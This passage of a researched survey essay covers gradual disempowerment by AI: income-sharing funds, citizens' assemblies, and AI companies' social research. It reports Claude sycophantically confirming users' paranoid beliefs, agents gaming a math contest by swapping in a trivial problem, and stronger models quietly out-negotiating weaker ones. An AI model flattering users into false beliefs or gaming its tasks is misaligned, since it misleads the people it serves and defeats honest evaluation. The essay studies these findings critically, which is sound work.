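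The groups mainly reply by favoring safeguards that are hard to abuse. Hadshar's guide gives transparency and audits as examples, and advises against publishing detailed accounts of how a takeover might work. Forethought's coups report also proposes dividing oversight among the executive, legislators from all major parties, courts, outside auditors and, ideally, allied countries. It proposes contracts that would let companies as well as governments veto especially dangerous uses.

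This works better for some safeguards than for others. A public register of model fingerprints lets anyone check whether a model has changed, without giving any official the power to change it. But the report also suggests that regulators could require companies to seek approval before certain dangerous developments, and whoever grants that approval can favor a friendly company or demand something in return. Dividing the decision among several bodies helps only while those bodies are independent. A party that controls the presidency, the legislature and the courts could divide the decision among them and still control the outcome.

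## Which organizations design institutions for the transition?

Gradual disempowerment involves no plotters who could be stopped, so a few organizations are designing institutions or products meant to keep people influential. Windfall Trust wants to share income from AI, several democracy groups want to give people a say in decisions about AI, and the company Workshop Labs set out to keep individual workers useful. So far these organizations have produced many proposals and a few tested tools, most of which collect people's opinions.

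### What oil states suggest

Drago and Laine made a general argument for such work in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), before they started Workshop Labs. They predicted that AI would replace companies' workers from the bottom up, first through freezes on entry-level hiring and then through layoffs at higher and higher levels. Like the 2025 disempowerment paper, they argued that governments and companies would then have less reason to invest in people, but they relied much more on a comparison with countries that depend on oil revenue.

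The comparison draws on the "resource curse", Richard Auty's 1993 term for the tendency of countries rich in oil and minerals to do worse in the long run than countries without them. The economist Paul Krugman calls the idea "familiar though controversial". Norway is the obvious exception, and Drago and Laine list it among the states that earn most of their money from resources. It already had a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and still has one. In a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong, someone quotes the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who wrote in 1997 that economies shape institutions and institutions shape economies in return. If that is right, countries that build strong institutions before the AI money arrives have a better chance of avoiding the curse.

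Norway is less reassuring than it looks, because its government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and serve in the army. Drago and Laine are worried about a government that no longer needs its citizens' work. The Gulf monarchies are a closer parallel in one respect, because their citizens receive generous benefits but have very little political influence.

### Sharing the income

Windfall Trust began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Its original plan was a worldwide income floor, starting with the most economically vulnerable people. By late 2024 it was becoming a separate nonprofit.

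Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher, has since expanded on the idea in *The Missing Institution*, which proposes a global fund that would hold wealth from AI and make regular payments to individuals. One of her models is Alaska, which pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil revenue but can cut the payment when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians gives its members a firmer legal claim to its casino revenue and holds children's shares in trust until they grow up.

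Yelizarova also describes how such a scheme can fail. After the Soviet Union fell, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold the vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a few oligarchs ended up with much of the wealth. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, which she attributes to public information campaigns and a steadier economy.

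The money for a global dividend could come from several places, and she points out a weakness in each:

- AI companies could promise away part of any enormous profits, as in GovAI's Windfall Clause, but they can shift or hide profits.
- A public fund could acquire shares in the companies, but it would have to move early and guess which ones will profit.
- AI providers could make firms that automate much of their workforce pay into the fund, as long as no provider broke ranks.
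- Governments could tax AI profits and send some of the money abroad, if they managed to coordinate.

At the San Diego workshop, Yelizarova stressed that a basic income for the whole world would be enormously expensive. Alaska's dividend is typically between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, and paying that to the world's roughly eight billion people would cost about $8 trillion to $16 trillion a year. For comparison, Yelizarova cites the accounting firm PwC's estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world GDP by 2030.

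| Yearly payment | Who receives it | Yearly cost | Share of PwC's AI gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | The poorest tenth of humanity | $0.8 trillion | 5% |
| $1,000 | Everyone | $8 trillion | 51% |
| $2,000 | Everyone | $16 trillion | 102% |
| $10,000 | Everyone | $80 trillion | 510% |

Even a payment of $1,000 a year, less than $3 a day, would use up half of what PwC expected AI to add. The amount in the last row comes from Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*, which says that paying every American $10,000 a year would cost about $3 trillion annually.

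Voluntary gifts make little difference. Diamandis (2026) reports in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and that the company may be worth $1.5 to $2 trillion. Divided among everyone on Earth, those shares would be worth a one-time $9 to $13 per person.

The sum is less discouraging if AI causes very fast growth. PwC made its estimate in 2017, long before today's AI systems. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, the economy grows 18% a year, which would double it about every four years and soon make the cost look modest. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) derives how productive AI must become before its profits could pay for a basic income without new taxes. Yelizarova points out that goods may also get cheaper, so a small payment would buy more.

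Growth doesn't determine who would pay, however. PwC expected only $1.7 trillion of the $15.7 trillion it forecast to reach the Global South outside China, so most of the money would have to cross borders, to people who can't vote in the countries that send it. Economists often leave out the question of funding. Trammell and Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares the main proposals for universal redistribution but deliberately sets aside how a state would raise the revenue.

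In the interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud said that people who live on a fixed basic income would compete for money even within one country. He compared them to "baby birds cheeping", since whatever one group gets, another loses. Each group would have a reason to argue that its neighbors' way of life deserves less, and the government would have to choose between them. He conceded that everyone would still gain from persuading the government to pay more overall.

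The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) is a nonprofit that works on public participation in AI. Its *Predistribution over Redistribution* criticizes the Windfall Clause and recommends spreading the opportunity to benefit from AI before a few companies collect the profits. That would leave people less dependent on later generosity, but it assumes that people without much capital could still do something valuable with the opportunity.

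### Planning for 2030

Windfall Trust now mostly helps governments prepare, and has not built the fund. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes the trust as a "policy accelerator" and Brown as its founder and chief executive. One of its products is a catalog of other people's policy proposals, which the trust presented in *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*.

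It also runs scenario exercises. In one, over 40 economists, technologists and policy experts met in Washington and imagined a 2030 in which growth had nearly doubled but underemployment had risen from 8% to 14%, including among graduates. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, policymakers there predicted more unrest and fewer births, and thought retraining wouldn't be enough.

A second exercise, in July 2026, came closer to producing recommendations. The trust and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with outside groups, gathered 46 people from AI labs, unions, civil society and international organizations. They considered a "slow" future, in which people get fewer hours than they want and less predictable earnings, and a "fast" one, in which jobs disappear sooner than new ones appear. They then looked for policies worth starting in 2026 under either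 scenario.

Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* lists the proposals that did best in the voting. The groups that discussed the United States favored taxes on AI wealth, wider collective bargaining, and public services that don't depend on having a job. They preferred to expand Medicare and Social Security because there might be no time to set up new programs in the fast future. Those who discussed the rest of the world favored open models trained on local data, and procurement rules that protect workers.

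These votes are weak evidence that any of the policies would work, since participants started from a prepared list and tested nothing. The disagreements are more informative. Some Americans objected to government stakes in AI companies, which is close to one of Yelizarova's ways of funding a dividend. Some groups wanted triggers that would automatically expand unemployment insurance once conditions got bad enough, while others replied that governments have acted only after a crisis. A trigger would at least let voters decide while they still have bargaining power, though a later legislature could repeal it. Many participants worried that nothing on the list seemed big enough for the fast future.

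The trust is still active. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (August 2026) lists it as one of 14 grant recipients. The grant is for working groups on economic policy in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, plus an international one. Results are due in 2027.

### Giving people a say

The AI & Democracy Foundation, led by Aviv Ovadya, thinks that elected politicians and companies have poor incentives to limit AI, because doing so means giving up the chance of immense power. It promotes citizens' assemblies, whose members don't have to win elections or please investors. In an assembly, a representative group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, hears from experts, deliberates and makes recommendations.

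The foundation's staff have designed or led more than 30 such processes for governments and public utilities, so the method is well practiced. Getting governments to act on the results is harder. Ireland's assembly on abortion led to a referendum that changed the constitution in 2018, but the French government diluted or dropped many proposals from its citizens' convention on climate soon afterwards. Both governments needed votes and taxes from the people they had consulted, and a government that needed neither would find it easier to ignore an assembly. The foundation treats adoption as a separate part of its work, but it doesn't appear to have won any assembly binding power over a major AI decision.

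In June 2026, it was coordinating an international network on technology for deliberation, according to DemocracyNext's *The Deliberation & Technology (DelibTech) Network* (2026). In August, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) recommended the organization to newcomers as a hub for funding and coordinating work on AI and democracy.

In 2023, CIP and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. "Collective Constitutional AI" (2024) reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on rules from Anthropic's staff, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The experiment shows that public input needn't make a model worse, but Anthropic decided whether to use the rules, so participants had influence only as long as the company wanted their input. CIP later ran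 repeated surveys about AI in dozens of countries, until at least 2025.

The AI Objectives Institute built Talk to the City, a tool that uses a language model to sort large numbers of comments into claims, with links to the original comments. It could help an official who wants to read ten thousand letters. It is unclear whether the institute is still active in late 2026.

Reading letters is still a slow way to govern if AI speeds up everything else. In Vancouver, Ovadya suggested AI delegates, systems that would take part in decisions on a person's behalf. A delegate could take part in many consultations that the person would never hear about, but it would need an accurate model of what that person cares about.

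### Full-stack alignment

The Meaning Alignment Institute works on designing institutions for the transition. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should align AI systems together with the institutions around them, because a well-behaved AI inside a company with bad incentives will serve those incentives. Its 33 authors include Duvenaud, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Fazl Barez.

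They propose describing what people want to an AI with "thick models of value", structured descriptions that separate lasting values from passing wants and connect one person's good to other people's. They object to the two usual methods. One is to rank preferences, as markets and elections do, but someone who watches short videos until two in the morning has shown a preference for them and may still wish they had phoned a friend. The other is to write instructions in ordinary prose, which different readers can interpret differently. In a podcast with Jim Rutt, Joe Edelman described values as policies about what to pay attention to when making a choice.

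Three of the institute's researchers had tried an early version with 500 Americans, in "What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" (2024). A chatbot asked each participant how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as one for advice about abortion, and summarized the answers as a value, a short description of what to pay attention to. Participants then read about people who moved from one value to another and judged whether those people had become wiser. The researchers combined the judgments into a "moral graph", which shows which values participants thought wisest in which situations. About 89% felt that the process represented them well, and as many thought the result fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

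That result is encouraging for such a divisive subject, but nothing was at stake, so it doesn't show that people would accept a real decision that went against them. Letting a system decide which wants are genuine is also risky. You can buy a cigarette in a market whatever your deeper values are, but an institution that claims to know those values could refuse to sell you one for your own good. Edelman and Rutt discussed a related risk, that AI assistants could manipulate the people they serve.

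The institutional half of the program is mostly still at the proposal stage. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* describes AI-powered representatives that negotiate for their constituents in real time, and Edelman told Rutt about a "super negotiator" for contracts. In June 2025, the institute outlined a new kind of market intermediary for the economy after AGI and announced an experiment, but no results seem to be public. The December 2025 paper is the latest clear sign of the institute's activity.

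### Forecasting the effects of a decision

Voters and officials could use forecasts from Metaculus, Deger Turan's platform, to compare policies, such as how many people would be out of work in 2030 with and without a tax on AI profits. In October 2024, Metaculus and the research group Convergence Analysis brought 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters to Boston to assess how AI would affect the economy by 2030, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI's Role in Reshaping Power Distribution*.

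A forecast helps people steer events only if somebody with power acts on it, and machines are starting to do the forecasting. In Metaculus's latest comparison, which Ben Wilson published in December 2026 as "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results", ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots were statistically tied. Such bots may give citizens cheap, good advice, but they also remove one more task for which institutions needed people.

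### Can better tools keep workers in demand?

Drago and Laine wanted AI to spread widely so that ordinary people would stay economically relevant, and Workshop Labs was their attempt to build tools for this. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud described it as a way for people to create and own digital "clones" of their expertise, which might extend the period when AI makes human workers more valuable.

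A bookkeeper at a building firm knows which supplier always bills late and which client pays only after a phone call. A general-purpose model doesn't have this information. With a model trained on her work, she might serve five firms instead of one if she owns it, but if her employer owns it, the firm can keep the model and let her go. Employers usually control the records that people produce at work.

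The market seems to be shifting in favor of employers. Workshop Labs has since made a deal with Thinking Machines, the AI company of former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, and it is unclear how far Workshop Labs continues on its own. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the model as a bet that businesses want AI they can customize, even if it isn't the strongest available. A business could give each employee a personal model, but it has little reason to let employees take those models to a competitor.

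Even a worker who owns her model may not keep her advantage for long. *Brief #13* summarizes a model by three MIT economists, Farboodi, Koh and Xia, in which doing a task produces the data that later automates it. Hard-to-automate tasks pay well for a while, but the high pay attracts more work, which produces more data and makes automation more worthwhile. Data from one task also helps automate similar ones. Wages eventually stagnate unless new tasks that differ enough from the old ones keep appearing.

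Ownership helps workers less if their knowledge overlaps. Suppose a software company needs the records of one good bookkeeper to automate the work of twenty. Any of them could charge a high price if the other nineteen refused to sell, but each has a reason to sell first, so the price falls toward the lowest amount any of them would accept. A union could bargain for all twenty. Tools for individual ownership would therefore work better alongside the collective bargaining that participants in Washington favored.

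Anthropic has also observed its users increasingly handing over whole tasks instead of working alongside its model, and it expects the trend to speed up. Similarly, in chess, a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone for some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but today the person adds almost nothing.

Tools like those Workshop Labs planned can probably delay the replacement of workers in jobs that depend on private, local knowledge. Labor protections could extend the delay by limiting what employers may record, and some everyday work doesn't produce the data that models need. None of this would help a bookkeeper whose work a general model can already do without her records.

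## What do social and economic researchers inside AI companies study?

AI companies can see which tasks users give a model, what they ask it to change and whether they come back the next day. Few people outside the companies have records like these. The companies' researchers have used them mainly to study jobs and individual users, and have published much less on whether people are losing influence over employers and governments. Anthropic has published the most, including the first large study of disempowerment in real conversations.

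### Anthropic's teams

In March 2026, Anthropic combined three research teams into the Anthropic Institute, which started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads it as Head of Public Benefit. The Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI, Economic Research studies jobs and the wider economy, and the Frontier Red Team tests the limits of the models' most dangerous abilities.

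Anthropic didn't name the heads of the three teams in its announcement. Deep Ganguli led Societal Impacts in late 2025, and Peter McCrory appeared at Harvard in September 2026 as the company's chief economist. The founding hires included Anton Korinek, Matt Botvinick and Zoë Hitzig. Botvinick, a former DeepMind research director, leads work on AI and the rule of law. Hitzig came from OpenAI to connect the economic research to Anthropic's model training.

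Several questions in Anthropic's May 2026 research agenda for the institute are close to structural risk. They include what happens to a population's beliefs when many people consult the same few models, how anyone could detect a loss of critical thinking as people defer to AI, and whether workers can keep any power over how their jobs change. Another is whether AI companies and governments could speed up or slow down the spread of AI in each sector, much as a central bank uses interest rates to control inflation.

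Anthropic expects the institute's findings to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its board. The researchers may therefore influence company decisions through the trust, though outsiders can't easily tell whether a finding has changed one.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, the study closest to gradual disempowerment, came out in January 2026, before the institute existed. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had both helped write the 2025 disempowerment paper. Douglas was by then working with Jan Kulveit's research group and the University of Toronto. Sharma led the study and has since left Anthropic.

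They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub. It might pressure her into putting economic growth ahead of wildlife when she doesn't rank them that way. Or she might ask it to write her comment to the planners, then send a comment that doesn't express her view.

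A transcript seldom reveals a person's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's medicines and explains the illness, and so could override the patient's wishes, even if the doctor never does.

The sample was 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website from December 12 to 19, 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations, using an Anthropic system called Clio. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and described what had happened. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group without quoting anyone at length.

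| Kind of distortion | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves decisions in many parts of life to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

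The last column also counts cases that started from moderate potential, so it isn't a subset of the column before it.

Of the severe risks, the potential to distort beliefs was the most common, appearing in about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and his co-authors calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of use.

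False beliefs came more often from Claude agreeing with users than from Claude making things up. Users brought a suspicion, such as that colleagues and police were stalking them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Users then built on each answer, and the story usually grew. When users asked for moral judgments, Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Other users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. Some later regretted this, and one group of summaries includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

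The researchers also looked for four conditions that might make users easier to influence: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. As these conditions became more severe, the potential for disempowerment generally rose, and so did the share of cases where it seemed to have actually happened.

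These figures are probably right to within an order of magnitude, but I wouldn't lean on the decimals.

On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy on very rare cases. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of the roughly 1,140 conversations flagged in this sample for severe distortion of beliefs would be false alarms. The study also missed cases, because the first filter lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations and someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude. Most users who acted on false beliefs went on believing them.

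### Is it getting worse, and do users mind?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year but stayed below 10%. It rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took several months, so the new models can't fully explain it.

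People were also using Claude more for personal matters, but the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in it, or the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. If 1,000 people a month rate a conversation and 20 of those conversations are potentially disempowering, the rate is 2%. If 500 people then stop leaving ratings because better models make no coding errors for them to complain about, the rate doubles to 4%, even though people are using Claude the same way. The study can't separate these explanations.

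More worryingly, users gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs up more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion. They also did so when they had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, but that is partly circular, since the researchers detected many of these cases through expressions of regret.

A company that trained its models to win such ratings could make the problem worse. To test this, Sharma and his co-authors used an Anthropic preference model, which scores answers during training, to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share that were disempowering. The model's scores therefore neither reflected users' apparent preference for these answers nor counteracted it.

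### From one user to a society

Harm to individual judgment is only indirect evidence of gradual disempowerment. By the study's definition, a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values within it can be situationally empowered. The same could be true of a citizen whose government no longer needed her work and ignored her vote. Sharma and his co-authors accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the situational disempowerment they measured.

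They do suggest a connection. Before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams mostly pass on the AI's judgments, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. The study doesn't test this, and its highest rates are for relationships, not for the work of institutions such as ministries and banks. It also covers only the consumer website, so it would miss a welfare office that replaced its caseworkers with Claude through a business account.

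The severity of individual cases is also a poor guide to social effects. If one user in 1,300 comes to believe in a conspiracy, an election result will hardly change. But a model that moved everyone's opinion slightly in the same direction could decide a close election, even though each conversation would look harmless. Detecting such a shift would require comparing the opinions of large groups over time, which is closer to the institute's question about shared beliefs.

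### The Economic Index

Anthropic's longest-running project of this kind is its Economic Index (page last updated June 26, 2026), which tracks the tasks people give Claude by occupation and region. This year's reports have added measures that bear more directly on whether people or Claude are in charge. The January report introduced estimates of how complex each task is, how often Claude succeeds and how much autonomy people give it.

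The same report found that people use Claude for tasks that need more education than the average task in the economy. If those tasks disappeared from people's jobs, the remaining work would be less skilled. In Anthropic's example, travel agents would lose the complicated planning and keep the routine ticket purchases. The index records what people ask Claude to do, not how their employers respond, so this is a thought experiment about what could happen to jobs.

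In March, the researchers found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newcomers, even on similar tasks and with the same model, according to PPC Land. Either people learn to use AI well, or those who are good at it keep using it. If learning explains much of the gap, early users could gain a growing advantage over everyone else.

The June report added a survey of about 9,700 users. Roughly half thought AI could already handle at least 50% of their work tasks, and 35% expected it to handle most or nearly all of them within a year, according to Enterprise DNA. Respondents had chosen to use Claude, and many worked in computing, so the figures don't represent workers in general.

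In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared what the company's staff and the US public expect from AI. More than half of staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with only 5% of US workers. Similarly, 91% of staff thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of US adults. Staff know the technology better, but their work is also unusually easy to automate, and they chose to join a company that expects rapid progress. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment.

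### Fewer beginners, and too much to read

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is one of two studies from that autumn that look inside organizations. Researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but less hiring. This fits the payroll and job-posting data that outside economists have used, though interviews with Anthropic's own customers are a less neutral source.

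The other study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. By August, the agents employees used interactively ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts.

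Human attention now limits what the agents can usefully produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers now value judgment and autonomy more than technical knowledge.

This may be the most useful finding for anyone studying gradual disempowerment. Suppose an insurance manager has agents that draft 300 claims decisions a day, and she has time to read 30. She is still responsible for all 300, and the organization chart is the same as before, but in practice she controls only the 30 she reads and any rules she has given the agents for the rest. Wilmers and colleagues measured the reading burden, but their main findings don't include which decisions employees had stopped making themselves.

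McCrory has spoken more openly about AI's wider economic effects than one might expect of a company economist. According to Zhao Ying's Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn, McCrory said at Harvard that he expected AI to increase inequality, partly because its main adopters are highly paid and highly skilled. He also described a tax on tokens, the units in which Anthropic and other companies sell AI output, as a possible way to limit excessive automation, comparable to a carbon or tobacco tax.

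### OpenAI

Ronnie Chatterji became OpenAI's first chief economist in October 2024, with a brief to study AI's economic effects and help spread its benefits, according to OpenAI (2024). He still held the post in August 2026, when OpenAI's *AI and the Next Development Leap* (2026) announced a talk with him. OpenAI's job advertisement *Economist* lists labor markets, firms, market dynamics and the wider economy as the Economic Research team's subjects. It places the team under Finance, which suggests that the team reports to the finance chief, though a careers page is weak evidence of reporting lines.

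The best-known study from OpenAI's economic research team is "How People Use ChatGPT" (2025), by Chatterji, Hitzig and five others. The researchers classified messages automatically so that nobody had to read them. At the time, about 700 million people were sending some 18 billion messages a week. The share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53% to 73% in a year.

In OpenAI's study, 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, or roughly 340 million a week. Anthropic's researchers found the most potential for disempowerment in conversations of this kind. OpenAI's study classified what people were asking for and didn't try to measure whether the answers distorted their judgment, so nobody can say whether ChatGPT's rates are higher or lower than Claude's. Sharma and his co-authors have published their prompts and rating scales, so OpenAI could run a comparison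 fairly easily.

OpenAI also created GDPval, a test of whether AI can do paid professional work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When the test came out in September 2025, the best model equaled or beat the human on just under half the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so on about 71% in December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

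GDPval measures whether AI is becoming the more competitive choice for one task after another, as the disempowerment argument assumes. But each task comes with its goal and materials already specified, so the test leaves out decisions such as a lawyer's judgment about whether a client should sue. Those decisions have more influence over what happens than the tasks the test includes.

OpenAI is opening some of its work to outsiders. It says Annie Liang of Northwestern University is one of its part-time economists in residence. In June 2026, it launched an exchange through which selected researchers carry out projects on AI's economic effects (OpenAI, 2026).

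### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have a public unit like the Anthropic Institute, and its relevant work comes from people in several roles. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher, led "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" (2024), a long report on topics including the manipulation of individual users and what might happen when millions of assistants interact. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the essay that introduced structural risk, works on safety and governance. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, advertised in January 2026 for an economist to report to him and lead a small team studying the economy after AGI.

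Seb Krier works on policy and is more optimistic than most people in this field. In "Coasean Bargaining at Scale" (2025), he argued that personal AI agents could make it easy for people to negotiate over problems that now require regulation. If a builder wants to work at night, for instance, his agent could offer compensation to his neighbors' agents, and each neighbor could name a price.

The scheme depends on the agents being fairly evenly matched. McCrory reported at Harvard that stronger models systematically got better deals when they negotiated with weaker ones, and that the people they represented didn't notice. The builder with the best agent would then pay his neighbors less than they could have got, without their realizing it. Giving everyone an equally good agent would solve this, but somebody would have to pay for it.

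*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), DeepMind's main report on the period after AGI, examines how AI might develop from roughly the level of a typical person to artificial superintelligence (ASI). To count as ASI in the report, an AI would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The report first appeared in June 2026. Its 14 authors include Gabriel, Dafoe and Legg, and Krier reviewed a draft.

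Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which could overlap: more computing power, new kinds of AI, large groups of AGIs working together, and AI that improves its own successors. Data shortages, cost, regulation or increasingly difficult research could slow any of these. They think progress is unlikely to stop exactly at the human level, and say that ASI within the next decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed".

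They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls by a factor of four each year, because better chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar annually and better algorithms cut the computing a task needs to about a third. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Today's AI abilities would become a cheap commodity even if AI stopped getting smarter, a result they call "Cognitive Industrialization".

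In Pascual Restrepo's model, the cost of replacing a person with computing power sets a ceiling on pay, so wages could fall as computing gets cheaper. If replacing an office worker costs $80,000 a year in computing now, and that cost falls to a quarter of its level each year, it would be $1,250 after three years. Genewein and colleagues say this cost may fall more slowly in practice, because buyers may need the newest and most expensive models, especially where they face competitors or attackers, and because AI research may absorb much of the new computing power.

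Genewein and colleagues place the social consequences outside their report's scope and assume that alignment will be solved well enough. They discuss society mostly as a possible obstacle, covering how accidents, public backlash and regulation might slow AI down. Petr Jedlička accused the disempowerment literature of leaving out this kind of resistance. But Genewein and colleagues suggest that military and economic competition could overwhelm it, because rivalry favors technologies that make states more competitive "irrespective of their implications for human welfare". They cite earlier work by Dafoe and Morgan MacInnes for this.

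That passage contains much of the argument for structural risk but doesn't develop it. The report's long list of research questions includes one on how the shift from labor to capital would affect human "empowerment". A report limited to technology can reasonably leave that to others, but it means DeepMind's most detailed public account of life after AGI has little on who would hold power.

One case is relevant to the fear that AI will obediently help people do wrong. Researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Other agents objected without being told to, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. The cheating continued because they had no way to punish it. Human officials who refuse an order can sometimes go to a court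 or a newspaper, and AI agents would need something similar for their refusals to matter.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's researchers have also studied jobs and judgment. In a paper also called "Working with AI", Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. They found that what AI does overlaps most with what people do at work in occupations such as translation, writing and sales. As with Anthropic's index, a large overlap doesn't show whether employers will use AI to help translators or to replace them.

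In "The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking" (2025), researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. People are poor judges of their own thinking, and a single survey can't show whether the confidence or the thinking habits came first. But the survey covers workplace use, where Anthropic's conversation study is least informative.

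### What the records could answer

The companies could go much further with the data they already have.

| Records | Published so far | A question they could help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer conversations | Topics, tasks and potential for disempowerment | Do users' opinions move toward those of the model? |
| Training and release histories | Little that outsiders can match to conversations | Do changes in a model precede changes in what people write? |
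| Business and government accounts | Use by task, and interviews with customers | How often does an organization act on AI output that nobody has reviewed? |
| Logs of AI agents | Agents' hours and output at Anthropic | Which decisions have employees stopped making? |

Tianyi Alex Qiu and Zhonghao He's team tried to answer the second question with WildChat. Unlike the team, OpenAI would know whether it had trained its models on those conversations. A company could also run the randomized experiment the team wanted, by giving some users slightly different versions of a model and comparing what users write some months later. Companies routinely test products this way, but a test of political opinions would need users' consent, and many would reasonably refuse.

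Privacy also limits research on the other questions. The tools that keep researchers from reading private conversations make it hard to follow one person long enough to see a change. Business customers may not want a supplier to study how they make decisions, and governments are likely to want it even less.

The institute's agenda covers surveillance, the concentration of AI use among firms and the power of workers, but it has no question about the political influence of AI companies. Privacy doesn't explain this gap, because studying that influence would require little private data. Lobbying records are public in many countries, and a company could add its own figures showing which public services depend on its models and how hard it would be for them to switch.

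The companies don't have some of the evidence. Anthropic or OpenAI could count how many benefit claims a welfare office processes with their models, but only the office knows how many rejected applicants reached a person, and how often that person had the authority to change the decision.

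## Which foundations pay for the research?

A study of who makes decisions in a welfare office would need funding from somebody other than the AI company that supplies the software, most likely a foundation. Two groups of foundations fund this kind of work. One is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk and has usually supported alignment research and AI governance. The other is public-interest foundations, such as Ford and MacArthur, that came to AI from work on democracy, labor and civil rights. Both groups pay for research on concentrated power in the AI industry, but they give to different organizations. Neither seems to have a large grant program devoted to gradual disempowerment.

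### Longview's call for proposals

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, ran the broadest funding call on extreme power concentration and closed it on July 2, 2026. It expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, with larger renewals for successful projects. It did not publish a total budget.

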